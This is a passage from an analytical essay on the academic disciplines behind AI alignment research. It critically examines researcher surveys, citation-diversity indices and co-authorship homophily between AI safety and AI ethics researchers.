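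In their written answers, several respondents called for collaboration with cognitive psychologists and behavioural scientists. Other suggestions included neuroscience, game theory, law, sociology and philosophy, especially the theory of knowledge. One respondent complained that the field was dominated by computer scientists who knew little about human nature, a claim the survey's organisers did not vouch for. When asked to describe a typical alignment researcher, respondents tended to describe someone with mathematical ability and a background in science or engineering.

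These answers show how the field's members see it, and their view can lag behind changes in its membership or exaggerate its most visible part. Berg and colleagues had a language model summarise the written answers, because there were so many and because they had strong opinions of their own on the questions. They then picked four takeaways from the summary. They also published the original answers, so readers can check how many people called for psychologists.

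Berg and colleagues' article reports the respondents' age, sex, politics, personality, experience and employers, but not their academic fields. The anonymised data are available through the project's public code repository, *alignment survey dashboard*. If the survey asked about degrees or fields, someone could use these data to produce a breakdown by field.

### Was the 2024 sample too junior?

One reader who had started the survey and given up doubted that most people would call the respondents alignment researchers. The reader suspected that busy, established researchers would ignore a form from a little-known company, so the respondents would be more junior and often not employed full-time in alignment. The reader also expected that many of the "leaders" in the sample ran small or informal organisations, but admitted that all of this was speculation.

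The organisers replied that about 80 per cent of the respondents were receiving funding for their work and about 75 per cent had been doing it for more than a year. They listed employers and programmes that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. They also calculated that a $40 donation for 15 minutes of work came to $160 an hour, which ought to have appealed even to busy people who give to charity.

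The reply shows that most respondents were active in the field, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. An organisation needed only one respondent to get on the list, and AI Safety Camp is on it twice, the second time under its initials. One employee of Anthropic can't represent the company's researchers. Berg and colleagues also report that only about 40 per cent of the sample had been involved in alignment for two years or more, so the group is fairly junior, even if most of them have funding. Of Bo and colleagues' respondents, 85 per cent reported at least two years of research experience, but their questionnaire asked about AI research in general, which would make the figure higher.

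Seniority could affect the answers. Another respondent found in the data that about 55 per cent of those who had published an alignment paper supported pausing AI development, compared with about 75 per cent of those who hadn't. The organisers said that their main results held up when they filtered the sample in different ways. This suggests the results are reliable for the people who answered, but filtering can't account for senior researchers who didn't take the survey.

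The donations may have attracted some groups more than others. The same respondent heard about the survey in AI Safety Camp's chat channel while the camp was short of money, and filled it in partly to help. The camp received $1,480 of the $3,720 (40 per cent) that Berg and colleagues report giving away, more than any other organisation. The organisers pointed out that only seven of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp. They added that the camp had appealed publicly for funds, so many of the donations could have come from sympathisers, though the totals can't confirm this.

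### A direct question about home discipline

Müller and Bostrom's survey about when machines would be able to do most human jobs ended with three questions about the respondents themselves. One was "What is your main home academic discipline?" Neither of the later write-ups answers that question.

| Home discipline | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 107 | 63% |
| Philosophy | 20 | 12% |
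| Psychology or cognitive science | 14 | 8% |
| Mathematics or physics | 10 | 6% |
| Another discipline | 9 | 5% |
| Engineering, other than computer science | 6 | 4% |
| Biology, physiology or neuroscience | 3 | 2% |
| None | 1 | 1% |

The respondents were AI experts in 2012 and 2013, when alignment research barely existed under that name, so the 63 per cent is not an estimate for alignment researchers now or then. It is useful as an example of how to ask the question and of how the choice of respondents affects the answer.

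Müller and Bostrom approached four groups and, unlike the organisers of the later surveys, reported how many people in each one replied:

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% |
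| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |

A quarter of the replies came from a conference with "philosophy" in its name, which Müller had organised. Without it, there would probably have been far fewer philosophers. The Greek association, which accepts only published AI researchers, was by far the largest group but supplied the fewest replies. If its members had replied at the same rate as the people at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, there would have been about 136 more responses. If all of those had come from computer scientists, the computer-science share would have risen from 63 to 79 per cent, and the philosophers' share would have fallen from 12 to 7 per cent.

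The 170 responses may also come from fewer than 170 people. Müller and Bostrom sent one questionnaire to anyone who belonged to several groups, but counted the reply once for each group. That makes sense for comparing the groups, but it can inflate the total.

Müller and Bostrom checked whether the people who had not replied had different expectations about the arrival of advanced AI. They picked 28 of them at random from two of the groups and pressed them by email to answer, but only three did. They did not use these replies to check whether the missing people came from different disciplines. One refusal suggests that discipline could have affected who replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. If philosophers were more likely than computer scientists to reject the survey's premise, they would also be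 more likely to be missing from the count.

A researcher's home discipline is also an imperfect guide to their technical skill. On a scale from 0 to 9, the respondents rated their own expertise in technical AI work at 6.26 on average, though more than a third of them came from outside computer science. Some of the philosophers and psychologists may have known a lot about building AI systems, in which case a study that classified them as non-technical by discipline would have been wrong.

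The same question would need some changes for alignment researchers. The list would have to separate machine learning from the rest of computer science. Respondents should give the field of their highest degree as well as their current one, as Pizzo and colleagues' science professors did, so that a physicist who now trains language models can report both. The list of current fields should leave out "AI alignment", because many people would choose it and not say which field they came from. The organisers should report the answers separately for each conference, forum or mailing list they used. If the share of computer scientists is similar in all of them, it is more likely to be roughly right for the field.

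Bo and colleagues could start without a new survey, since they already have the disciplines their respondents wrote in. Sorting the 93 short answers would take an afternoon, and even many answers like "interpretability" would help show whether people in this field still think of themselves as belonging to an academic discipline.

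## Which fields the papers cite

Two people who both describe their field as "AI alignment" may have read very different things. The earlier work that a set of papers draws on is called its knowledge base, and researchers usually infer it from the papers' reference lists.

A paper can draw on fields other than its authors' own, as when Amodei and colleagues drew on econometrics. If a philosopher wrote about whether a language model can lie and cited only machine-learning papers, the paper would count as philosophy by its author but as machine learning by its references.

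### The Rao-Stirling index

The Rao-Stirling index scores how varied a paper's references are, and it combines variety, balance and disparity, the three parts of diversity that Andrew Stirling distinguished. Stirling set out his framework in 2007, but *Interdisciplinarity as Diversity in Citation Patterns among Journals* (2018) traces the original formula to a 1982 paper by Rao. The index is

Δ = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of different fields i and j

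Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of the references that belong to fields i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two fields, from 0 (effectively the same) to 1 (as different as possible). The symbol Σ adds up the products for all the pairs. The examples below count each pair in both orders (computing with psychology and psychology with computing), so each calculation starts with a 2. Counting each pair once would halve every score.

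With both orders counted, the index has a simple meaning. If someone picks a reference at random, puts it back and picks again, the index is the average distance between the fields of the two references. Three invented papers show how it works:

| References | Calculation | Score | Score if every distance were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% computing, 10% psychology (distance 0.8) | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.18 |
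| 50% computing, 50% statistics (distance 0.2) | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 50% computing, 30% psychology, 20% philosophy (distances 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4) | 2 × (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4) | 0.428 | 0.62 |

In the last paper, computing is 0.8 from psychology and 0.7 from philosophy, and psychology is 0.4 from philosophy.

The paper with 10 per cent psychology scores higher than the one split evenly between computing and statistics, because statistics is much closer to computing than psychology is. If every distance were 1, the order would reverse. The score therefore depends on the distances as well as the shares. Researchers have to choose the distances, and they usually derive them from citation data, treating two fields as close if they cite similar work. Distances calculated across all of science would probably put philosophy far from machine learning,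 even if alignment researchers routinely cite the two together.

A study's result also depends on whether it scores papers one at a time or pools their references. If half the papers in a collection cite only computing and the other half only philosophy, with equally long reference lists, the pooled references would score 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, although each paper would score 0. The pooled score would make such a field look well integrated even though its two groups of researchers ignore each other's literature. *Analysing Institutions Interdisciplinarity by Extensive Use of Rao-Stirling Diversity Index* (Cassi, Champeimont and colleagues) shows how to split a collection's score into components, so a study needn't rely on the pooled figure alone.

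The formula can't account for references without a field label, as Calatrava Moreno, Auzinger and Werthner (2016) point out in *On the uncertainty of interdisciplinarity measurements due to incomplete bibliographic data*. They extended the index to give a range instead of a single score, and a free software package, *An Extended Rao-Stirling Diversity Index to Handle Missing Data*, calculates that range. Suppose a paper has 100 references: 72 to computing, eight to psychology and 20 with no label. Leaving out the 20 gives 0.144 again, but the true score would be 0.118 if all 20 were computing and 0.323 if all 20 were psychology. This problem is likely to be more common in alignment papers than in most others, because many of them cite forum posts and company reports that academic databases don't cover.

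Wrong labels can distort the results as much as missing ones, especially when a field's share is small. If a paper has 95 computing references and five psychology references, and a program labels four of the computing references as psychology, psychology's share rises from 5 to 9 per cent and the score from 0.076 to 0.131.

Even with perfect labels, the index gives every reference equal weight, whether it supplied a theory that shaped the whole paper or a formula used once. It also doesn't show whether the authors understood what they cited.

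### What language research cites

Language models came out of natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Its long-standing ties to linguistics make it a good test of how much a technical field keeps drawing on a neighbouring one. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, traced what researchers in the field cited from 1965 to 2022.

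Wahle and colleagues took 76,745 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of natural language processing conferences, and found about 3.1 million citations from those papers to other work. They labelled the cited works by field using Semantic Scholar, a database of academic publications. Its classifier uses a work's title and abstract to assign it to one or more of 23 fields, with an accuracy of 86 per cent. If a cited work had two fields, they counted one citation for each.

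| Field cited | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| Computer science | 81.8% |
| Linguistics | 7.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.8% |
| Psychology | 2.6% |
| Sociology | 1.0% |

Computer science's share of citations rose from about 54 per cent in 1990 to 83 per cent in 2020. Among citations to other fields, linguistics fell from 60.3 per cent in 2000 to 26.9 per cent in 2020, which would be less than 5 per cent of all citations that year. Mathematics gained much of the share that linguistics lost. Wahle and colleagues think this probably reflects the rise of mathematics-heavy methods such as deep learning.

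Of the citations to computer science, 11.1 per cent went to machine learning and 27.0 per cent to the rest of AI. Wahle and colleagues also write that machine learning received about as many citations as all the fields outside computer science combined, which would be roughly 18 per cent of the total. The two figures are hard to reconcile, though the gap may exist because a computing paper can belong to several subfields. On either figure, machine learning received much less than half of all citations, even though about four in five went to computer science.

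Wahle and colleagues compared the 2.6 per cent share that language research gives to psychology with the average across the 23 fields. Language research was 5.0 percentage points below it, which implies that the average was 7.6 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because the average includes psychologists citing one another. Language research exceeded the average share for computer science by 73.9 points, more than twice the 32.6 points by which computer scientists themselves exceeded it.

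Wahle and colleagues also calculated a diversity score, one minus the sum of the squared shares. This equals the Rao-Stirling index with every distance set to 1, so a citation to statistics would add as much as one to philosophy. If 81.8 per cent of citations go to one field, the score can't exceed 0.33, yet Wahle and colleagues report an overall score of 0.57. That may be an average over years or papers, since the early papers cited a wider mixture of fields. Their abstract reports a fall from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, but in the text 0.31 is the score for citations that language researchers received from others. For the citations they made, the text reports a fall of 0.18 between 1980 and 2020. All these figures show a decline, but the shares are safer to quote than the scores.

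These results stop in 2022, so they miss most of the research on today's language models. Alignment researchers who study language models probably cite many of the same papers, which is a reason to expect computer science to make up a large share of their citations too. This reasoning doesn't apply to the whole field, since someone writing on the Alignment Forum about the foundations of rational choice may hardly cite language research.

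Citation patterns also differed widely within language research. Other work on the same topic made up 65.7 per cent of the citations in machine translation papers, but only 6.1 per cent in ethics papers. This is probably partly because there was much less work on ethics to cite. Still, the subfields differ so much that an average for language research is a poor guide to any one of them, and alignment is only partly a subfield of language research.

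### Psychology in language-model papers

In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied more recent papers and a single outside discipline, psychology. They collected 25,843 papers from seven leading conferences and journals in machine learning and language processing, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 3,962 had "LLM" (large language model) or "language model" in the title or abstract. From that group, they kept the 1,006 papers that cited at least one work that Semantic Scholar, again the source of the labels, classed as psychology and not as computer science. Together, these papers cited 2,544 psychology works.

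About 25 per cent of the language-model papers cited some psychology. Jiang and colleagues' introduction describes all 25,843 papers as language-model research, but that was the total before they filtered them by search term. Using that total would give an incorrect figure of 4 per cent.

The 25 per cent is a share of papers and Wahle and colleagues' 2.6 per cent is a share of citations, so the figures are not comparable and could both be true of the same literature. If a quarter of papers cited four psychology works each, and every paper had 50 references, psychology would receive 2 per cent of the citations.

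A paper can cite psychology without taking up any idea about how the mind works. Four of the ten most cited psychology works describe methods that a computer scientist can use for measuring or analyzing data. The top two, a 1971 paper by Joseph Fleiss and a 1960 paper by Jacob Cohen, each give a formula for how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Researchers who hire people to label data use these formulas to check that the labels are consistent. The other two are Charles Spearman's paper on measuring correlation and Rensis Likert's on rating scales. A fifth work in the top ten is about neural networks that forget old tasks when they learn new ones, which many readers would consider a computing topic even though it is labeled psychology.

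Other works in the top ten did supply ideas. Three concern theory of mind, the ability to recognise that other people have their own beliefs and intentions, and one is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's study of the mental shortcuts people use when they are uncertain. Jiang and colleagues also counted citations to whole theories. Dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, deliberate ones, received the most, 434, while theory of mind received 309.

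These counts depend on a language model, which used titles and abstracts to classify psychology works by the theories they involved. They also don't measure how closely researchers followed a theory. Classical test theory, which treats a test score as a true score plus an error, received 145 citations, but Jiang and colleagues found that few of the papers modelled the error at all. Many only tested a system on a range of questions and averaged the results.

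Jiang and colleagues then looked at how papers used theory of mind, and describe four common kinds of misuse.

In some papers, AI researchers treated two different psychological tests as equivalent. In the Sally-Anne test, a child has to predict where Sally will look for an object that someone moved while she was away, which requires understanding that Sally can be wrong about the world. A harder test, about an ice cream van, asks what one person thinks another person believes. Psychologists distinguish between the two because they make different mental demands.

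Other papers cited only famous works, such as a 1978 article on chimpanzees and a 1985 study of autistic children, when less famous ones would have suited them better. For researchers interested in how a model's abilities develop during training, Jiang and colleagues recommend a 2004 study in which children attempted tasks of increasing difficulty.

A third group misread or overstated the findings. Some used brain-imaging studies to support claims about social behaviour. Others cited research on children's gaze as evidence that a model might have an implicit theory of mind, without mentioning the dispute over whether the children were just looking at whatever caught their attention.

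Many authors relied on other AI papers' summaries of psychology research and didn't cite the original work. Those references count as computing, so psychology's influence is missing from the data. Citations to Fleiss and Cohen inflate psychology's total because they reflect little influence from the field, and nobody knows whether the two errors cancel out.

Jiang and colleagues give examples of these mistakes but don't report how often they occurred. Theory of mind may also be unusual because it is so popular with AI researchers. Jiang and colleagues may have missed some psychology works in their labeling, and they left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where they say much of the clinical and educational work appears.

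This study comes closer to alignment than Wahle and colleagues' does. It covers the right years and the right kind of system, and one of the eight groups Jiang and colleagues sorted the papers into deals with bias, morality and culture, including how to align models with different moral and cultural views. But papers on training models to follow people's preferences could equally be in the group on adapting models efficiently, so no single group corresponds to alignment. The 25 per cent figure is best read as a rough indication for alignment papers at these conferences, and it doesn't cover governance research, philosophy or the forums.

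There is less evidence about machine learning as a whole. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) compares AI subfields by entropy, which rises as citations spread more evenly over more disciplines. Machine learning and computer vision averaged about 2.0 and research on the web and information retrieval about 1.4, with little change over time. It is unclear whether these are citations made by each subfield or citations to it. The study calls them both "cited literature" and "knowledge output", and it suggests that machine learning scored highly because its techniques have so many applications. That would explain why other disciplines cite machine learning, but not what machine-learning researchers cite.

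### What is known about alignment papers

Searches of arXiv found no study that counted the disciplines cited by a defined set of alignment papers, though one may exist elsewhere. The quantitative reviews of AI safety by Juric and colleagues and by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count publications and the words in them, not the fields those publications cite. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) credits Roytburg and Miller with a finding about citations between safety and ethics researchers, but they measured co-authorship.

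*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, lists subjects that researchers have applied to the problem. They include psychology and cognitive science for understanding what values are, philosophy and law for questions such as moral hazard, and the humanities for how people cooperate and make decisions. The list shows that alignment research draws on fields outside computing, but not how heavily, because it doesn't show how many papers used each subject.

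*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about ideas borrowed from other fields. It reviews 94 papers on value alignment and records what each one assumed about values. Of these papers, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used people's preferences as a substitute for values. The methods in 87 per cent relied on utility maximisation, the idea from economics that an agent chooses the option whose outcomes score highest on a single scale of how good they are.

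If this is right, economics has greatly influenced alignment research, and a count of references might miss most of that influence. A researcher who trains a language model on people's choices between two answers can cite the machine-learning papers that introduced the method without citing any economists. Smart and colleagues didn't count references, so they can't show how often this happened.

Smart and colleagues' figure of 87 per cent for utility maximisation is partly a result of how they found the papers. They began with four well-known papers, all connected with training models on human preferences. They found 576 later papers that cited these, ranked them by number of citations and cut the list to 94. They acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into this kind of training, so a high figure is unsurprising. A search that began with four papers on interpretability or AI governance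 would probably have found much less of it. The readers also had to use their judgement, and pairs of them agreed 84 per cent of the time about utility maximisation and 75 per cent of the time about whether a paper defined values.

### What a direct measurement would need

The reference lists are mostly public, so someone could do the missing study fairly easily. They could start with the open collection that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assembled for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. It has 1,780 papers on AI safety, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and classified 95.4 per cent as disengaged. That result doesn't show which disciplines the papers cite, because a paper that cited only moral philosophy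 and one that cited only machine learning could both count as disengaged.

The study would first have to separate alignment papers from the rest of the safety collection and add a sample of forum posts, treating their links as references. It would then need complete reference lists and a field label for every item. Semantic Scholar's 23 fields are too broad because they put all of machine learning under computer science, so the labels should separate it from the rest of computing. People should check several hundred labels by hand, with extra checks for small fields such as philosophy and law, where a few errors can change the result most.

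Researchers should report each discipline's share of the references as well as any index, since very different mixtures can have the same score. They should calculate both the shares and the index in two ways, by pooling all the references and by averaging over papers, because pooling makes a survey article with 500 references count as much as ten papers with 50 each. They should also publish the distances they used and the range of scores that the unlabelled references allow.

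A comparison group would make the figures easier to interpret. If 85 per cent of alignment papers' references were to computing, that share might seem high on its own but low compared with 95 per cent for other machine-learning papers from the same conferences and years.

Someone should read a random sample of the citations to other disciplines and record whether each is for a statistical tool, background or an idea the paper builds on. If psychology received 10 per cent of the references, but most of those were to Fleiss and Cohen, the figure would mainly reflect how often alignment researchers check whether their raters agree.

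## Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship is a better sign than citation that people from different fields work together, because it takes more commitment. A machine-learning researcher can cite Kahneman and Tversky without ever having met a psychologist. Co-authorship records also include group sizes, which Bo and colleagues lacked when their technical respondents reported little collaboration with other areas.

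No published study appears to have mapped collaboration between disciplines in alignment research. The closest, by Roytburg and Miller, compares people who write about AI safety with people who write about AI ethics, and its main result is a percentage that is easy to misread.

### Homophily and its base rate

In a co-authorship network, each author is a point, and a link joins any two authors who have written a paper together. Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. If 150 of a network's 200 links join two people from the same group, its homophily is 75 per cent.

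Whether a given level of homophily is high depends on what chance would produce. Suppose 1,000 researchers belong to two groups of 500 and pick their co-authors at random. Each has 499 possible co-authors in their own group and 500 in the other, so homophily will be about 50 per cent. Chance produces more homophily when the groups are unequal. If one group has a share p of the field and everyone collaborates equally often, expected homophily is p² + (1 − p)², which is 68 per cent for a field split 80 to 20.

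Researchers also calculate homophily for one group at a time, as the share of links involving the group that stay inside it. If two equal groups mix at random, a quarter of the links join two members of group A, a quarter join two members of group B, and half join one of each. Group A is then involved in three-quarters of the links, and a third of those are internal. A homophily of 50 per cent is therefore what chance would produce for the whole network, but well above chance for one group.

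Papers with many authors also count for much more than others. A paper with two authors creates one link and a paper with 20 creates 190, so a few large teams can decide the result.

### Simulating chance

The simple formula assumes that everyone collaborates equally often. In real networks some authors have a hundred co-authors and others have two, so researchers usually estimate the effect of chance by simulation. They call the simulated networks null models, and two kinds are common.

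A program shuffles the labels by keeping every link and reassigning the group labels at random. It rewires the links by changing who is linked to whom while keeping everyone's label and number of links, so well-connected authors stay well connected. For example, it might replace the links Ana–Ben and Carla–Dev with Ana–Dev and Carla–Ben, then repeat such swaps thousands of times. Shuffling preserves the tight clusters that form when people work in the same laboratory, while rewiring breaks them up.

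The researcher then compares the real figure with, say, 1,000 simulated ones. If only five of those are at least as high, p is 0.005. A low p-value means that the simulated random process would rarely produce such a high figure, but not that the difference is large. In a network with thousands of links, even a difference of one or two percentage points can be statistically significant.

### How Roytburg and Miller labelled authors

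Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences: four on machine learning and AI in general, five on language processing, and three on ethics or safety. They drew up lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields. In a test on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords found 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers. But the false positive rates were 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics, so they used a language model to filter out irrelevant matches based on their titles and abstracts. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

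Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. They agreed with each other on 111, while one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but 111 divided by 120 is exactly 0.925, so this is evidently the plain rate of agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be lower, though the filter still looks good.

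The filter only decided which papers to keep, and the labels came from the keywords. A paper's score is its number of safety matches divided by its total number of matches. A score of 1 makes it a pure safety paper, a score of 0 makes it a pure ethics paper, and anything in between makes it mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way, across all their papers. Subtracting the repeat authors from the total gives the figures for people with one paper:

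| Label | Papers | Authors with one paper | Authors with two or more papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 (44.6%) | 8,401 (52.1%) | 1,233 (27.0%) |
| Pure ethics | 2,959 (45.9%) | 6,261 (38.8%) | 1,003 (22.0%) |
| Mixed | 609 (9.5%) | 1,464 (9.1%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |
| All | 6,442 | 16,126 | 4,564 |

Roytburg and Miller limited their author network to the 4,564 people with at least two papers because they found the full network too sparse to analyse. Just over half of these people are mixed, which is surprising given that the study describes a "schism".

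Repeat authors specialise only a little more than they would by chance, if the labels are right. If each author's papers were drawn at random from the collection, about 41 per cent of authors with two papers would be pure (0.446² + 0.459²), and a smaller share of those with more papers. The actual figure for repeat authors is 49 per cent.

But the labels are noisy. The safety list includes "AI transparency" and the ethics list includes "transparency", so any paper that uses the longer phrase matches both lists. "Testing" and "validation" are safety keywords, but research on bias in hiring software also involves testing and validation. Errors like these make authors who work in only one field appear to work in both, so the true degree of specialisation is probably higher than measured.

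### Why the overall figure exceeds both of its parts

Roytburg and Miller report a homophily of 83.1 per cent for the whole author network, 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics. An overall figure higher than both of its parts looks like a mistake, but it follows from the way they counted. These proportions, worked out from their percentages, reproduce all three figures:

| Kind of link | Share of all links |
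|---|---|
| Safety with safety | 47% |
| Ethics with ethics | 36% |
| Safety with ethics | 17% |

The overall figure is 47 + 36, or 83 per cent. The safety figure is 47 ÷ (47 + 17), about 73 per cent, and the ethics figure is 36 ÷ (36 + 17), about 68 per cent. The overall figure is higher because it counts each cross-link only once, while each cross-link lowers both the safety and ethics figures. The same calculation matches every overall figure in their table of results to within a tenth of a percentage point, including those they calculated after removing well-connected authors.

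The table has no row for mixed authors, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain what they did with them. They can't have left them out, because a network of only pure authors would have no links between safety and ethics, and its homophily would be 100 per cent by definition. A pure author has never written a paper with a keyword from the other field, so if a pure safety author and a pure ethics author wrote a paper together, its keywords would make at least one of them mixed.

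Roytburg and Miller probably put each mixed author on the side with more keyword matches. Counting every link involving a mixed author as a cross-link would fit the same arithmetic, but mixed authors make up half the network and tend to have more papers than the others, so they are unlikely to appear in only 17 per cent of the links. Either way, Roytburg and Miller's statement that over four-fifths of collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" is doubtful. If they did sort the mixed authors into sides, many of the people in those collaborations have written about both safety and ethics.

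Roytburg and Miller report that 83 per cent of co-authorship links join two authors from the same group, significantly more than in either of their null models. Safety authors account for about 55 per cent of link ends (the 47 per cent of links between two safety authors plus half of the 17 per cent that cross groups), so random mixing would put about 51 per cent of links within a group (0.55² + 0.45²). The observed share is roughly two-thirds of the way from there to complete separation.

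### Labels that depend on the links

Some of that gap would exist even if nobody preferred to work with their own side, because the same papers are used both to link researchers and to label them. When two people write a safety paper together, it links them and also makes both more likely to be labelled as safety researchers.

In a hypothetical field where people pick their co-authors at random, everyone writes two papers, each equally likely to be about safety or ethics. People who write one of each are given a safety or ethics label at random. Someone who has worked on a safety paper then has a 75 per cent chance of a safety label, because their other paper has a 50 per cent chance of being about safety, and if it is about ethics, they still have a 50 per cent chance of the safety label. Two co-authors therefore have a 62.5 per cent chance of sharing a label (0.75² + 0.25²). Shuffling the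 labels would reduce homophily to about 50 per cent, and a researcher could easily mistake the 12.5-point difference for evidence of a divide.

Fixed teams make the problem worse. If five people write all their papers together, they have the same score and so the same label. A field made up only of such teams would have a homophily of 100 per cent, even if every team worked on both subjects. Neither null model would account for this, because shuffling gives teammates different labels and rewiring splits them up.

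A better null model would shuffle the papers' labels, keep the author lists fixed, and recalculate each author's label. Homophily would probably still be higher than in the simulations, since 83 is well above 62.5, but the gap would be smaller.

Roytburg and Miller's second network mostly avoids this problem. Its points are papers, linked if they share an author, and each paper's label depends only on its text. Homophily is 71.2 per cent, compared with a base rate of about 52 per cent, calculated as before. This puts the network about 40 per cent of the way from random mixing to complete separation, while the author network is two-thirds of the way.

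The two networks measure slightly different things. The paper network shows how often authors stick to one subject from paper to paper, and it gives most weight to prolific authors, since someone with 20 papers creates 190 links. Roytburg and Miller attribute the paper network's lower figure to a few authors who work on both subjects, connecting the two literatures. That may be right, but the circular labelling would also make the author network look more divided than the paper network, even if there were no such authors.

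### Bridges between the groups

Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors, about 228 people, carry 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. If Ana and Carla have never written together but have both written with Ben, the shortest path between them runs through Ben. The study's abstract, including the version published in July 2026, states that 5 per cent of papers are responsible for more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics, but the matching figure in the results is for authors.

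With shuffled labels, the same 5 per cent of authors carry 86.4 per cent of the paths, so the division between safety and ethics adds less than two percentage points. Paths in most networks run through a few very well-connected people. With rewired links the figure is 77.0 per cent, so the concentration exceeds what the authors' numbers of links alone would produce, but this excess reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general.

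Roytburg and Miller's table of results doesn't support their further conclusion that the connections are fragile. They argue that removing the best-connected authors reduces the connections much faster than in the null models. But after they removed 200 authors, the share of paths carried by the top 5 per cent fell by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. They also emphasise that the share carried by the top 1 per cent falls to zero once 100 authors are removed. It falls to zero in both null models too, and the top 1 per cent is only about 46 people, so they may have removed all of them.

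Their figures on distance are better evidence of a divide. They calculated how many pairs of authors a chain of co-authors connects within a given number of steps:

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of mixed pairs are connected, clearly fewer than the 21.5 per cent expected with shuffled labels. But only 15.0 per cent of ethics pairs are connected at that distance, so an ethics author is more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author. The ethics authors therefore seem to be spread over many small groups, rather than forming one tight community separate from the safety authors. That would make sense, because the ethics keywords range from hate speech and deepfakes to copyright and labour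 rights, and people who work on these subjects may have little reason to collaborate.

### Whether papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for the divide in the text of papers instead of their author lists. The figures here come from their revised method of October 2026.

They started the safety collection with the 383 papers from Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's earlier review, many of which are about robustness to noisy data. They then added safety papers from individual researchers named in an earlier survey of the field and from a list of organisations that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the policy research organisation RAND. They counted every paper from the two ethics conferences as an ethics paper, including at least one on the inner workings of language models.

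A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions and priorities. Integration measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores of 1 and 2 as low, which gave them four types of paper:

| Type | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
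|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4 per cent of the 3,536 papers with a full text. Many of them use the other field's ideas but count as disengaged because of the scoring rules. The model was instructed to give an ethics paper on alignment, or a safety paper that also covers fairness, the lowest engagement score unless the paper discusses the other field as a field. About 25 per cent of the ethics papers and 40 per cent of the safety papers refer to the other field at least once, and most of those are also classed as disengaged.

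The 95.4 per cent also has no base rate to compare it with. A typical technical paper presents a method and results, and has little reason to discuss how its field relates to a neighbouring one. If 95 per cent of computer vision papers did not discuss how their field relates to robotics, few people would call that a divide. Scoring two ordinary neighbouring fields in the same way would show whether safety and ethics are unusual.

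Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by reading all 172 papers that it had first placed in one of the three rare types, plus 100 disengaged papers picked at random. Agreement with the model was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed, they then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if convinced. That raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62 and left 163 papers in the rare types. Only the first pair of figures is independent, because people who have read the model's reasons are more likely to agree with it, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the whole check an independent human verification.

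These errors hardly affect the main result. Even if the model was right about all 100 sampled disengaged papers, it could plausibly be wrong about 3 per cent of the other disengaged papers, or roughly 100, which would lower disengagement to about 93 per cent. The shares of the rare types are much less certain. For example, only six safety papers count as radical confrontation, so rescoring a few could change that share a lot.

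Of the 59 critical bridging papers, which connect the two fields, 31 per cent deal with moral reasoning to make AI systems safer or fairer, and 25 per cent deal with learning a reward from people. Each of these subjects appears in about 10 per cent of disengaged papers. None of the 59 is about resisting adversarial attacks, which 20 per cent of disengaged papers address. Alignment researchers may therefore have more contact with ethics than safety researchers as a whole do, and a collection with fewer papers on robustness would probably look less divided.

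### From communities to disciplines

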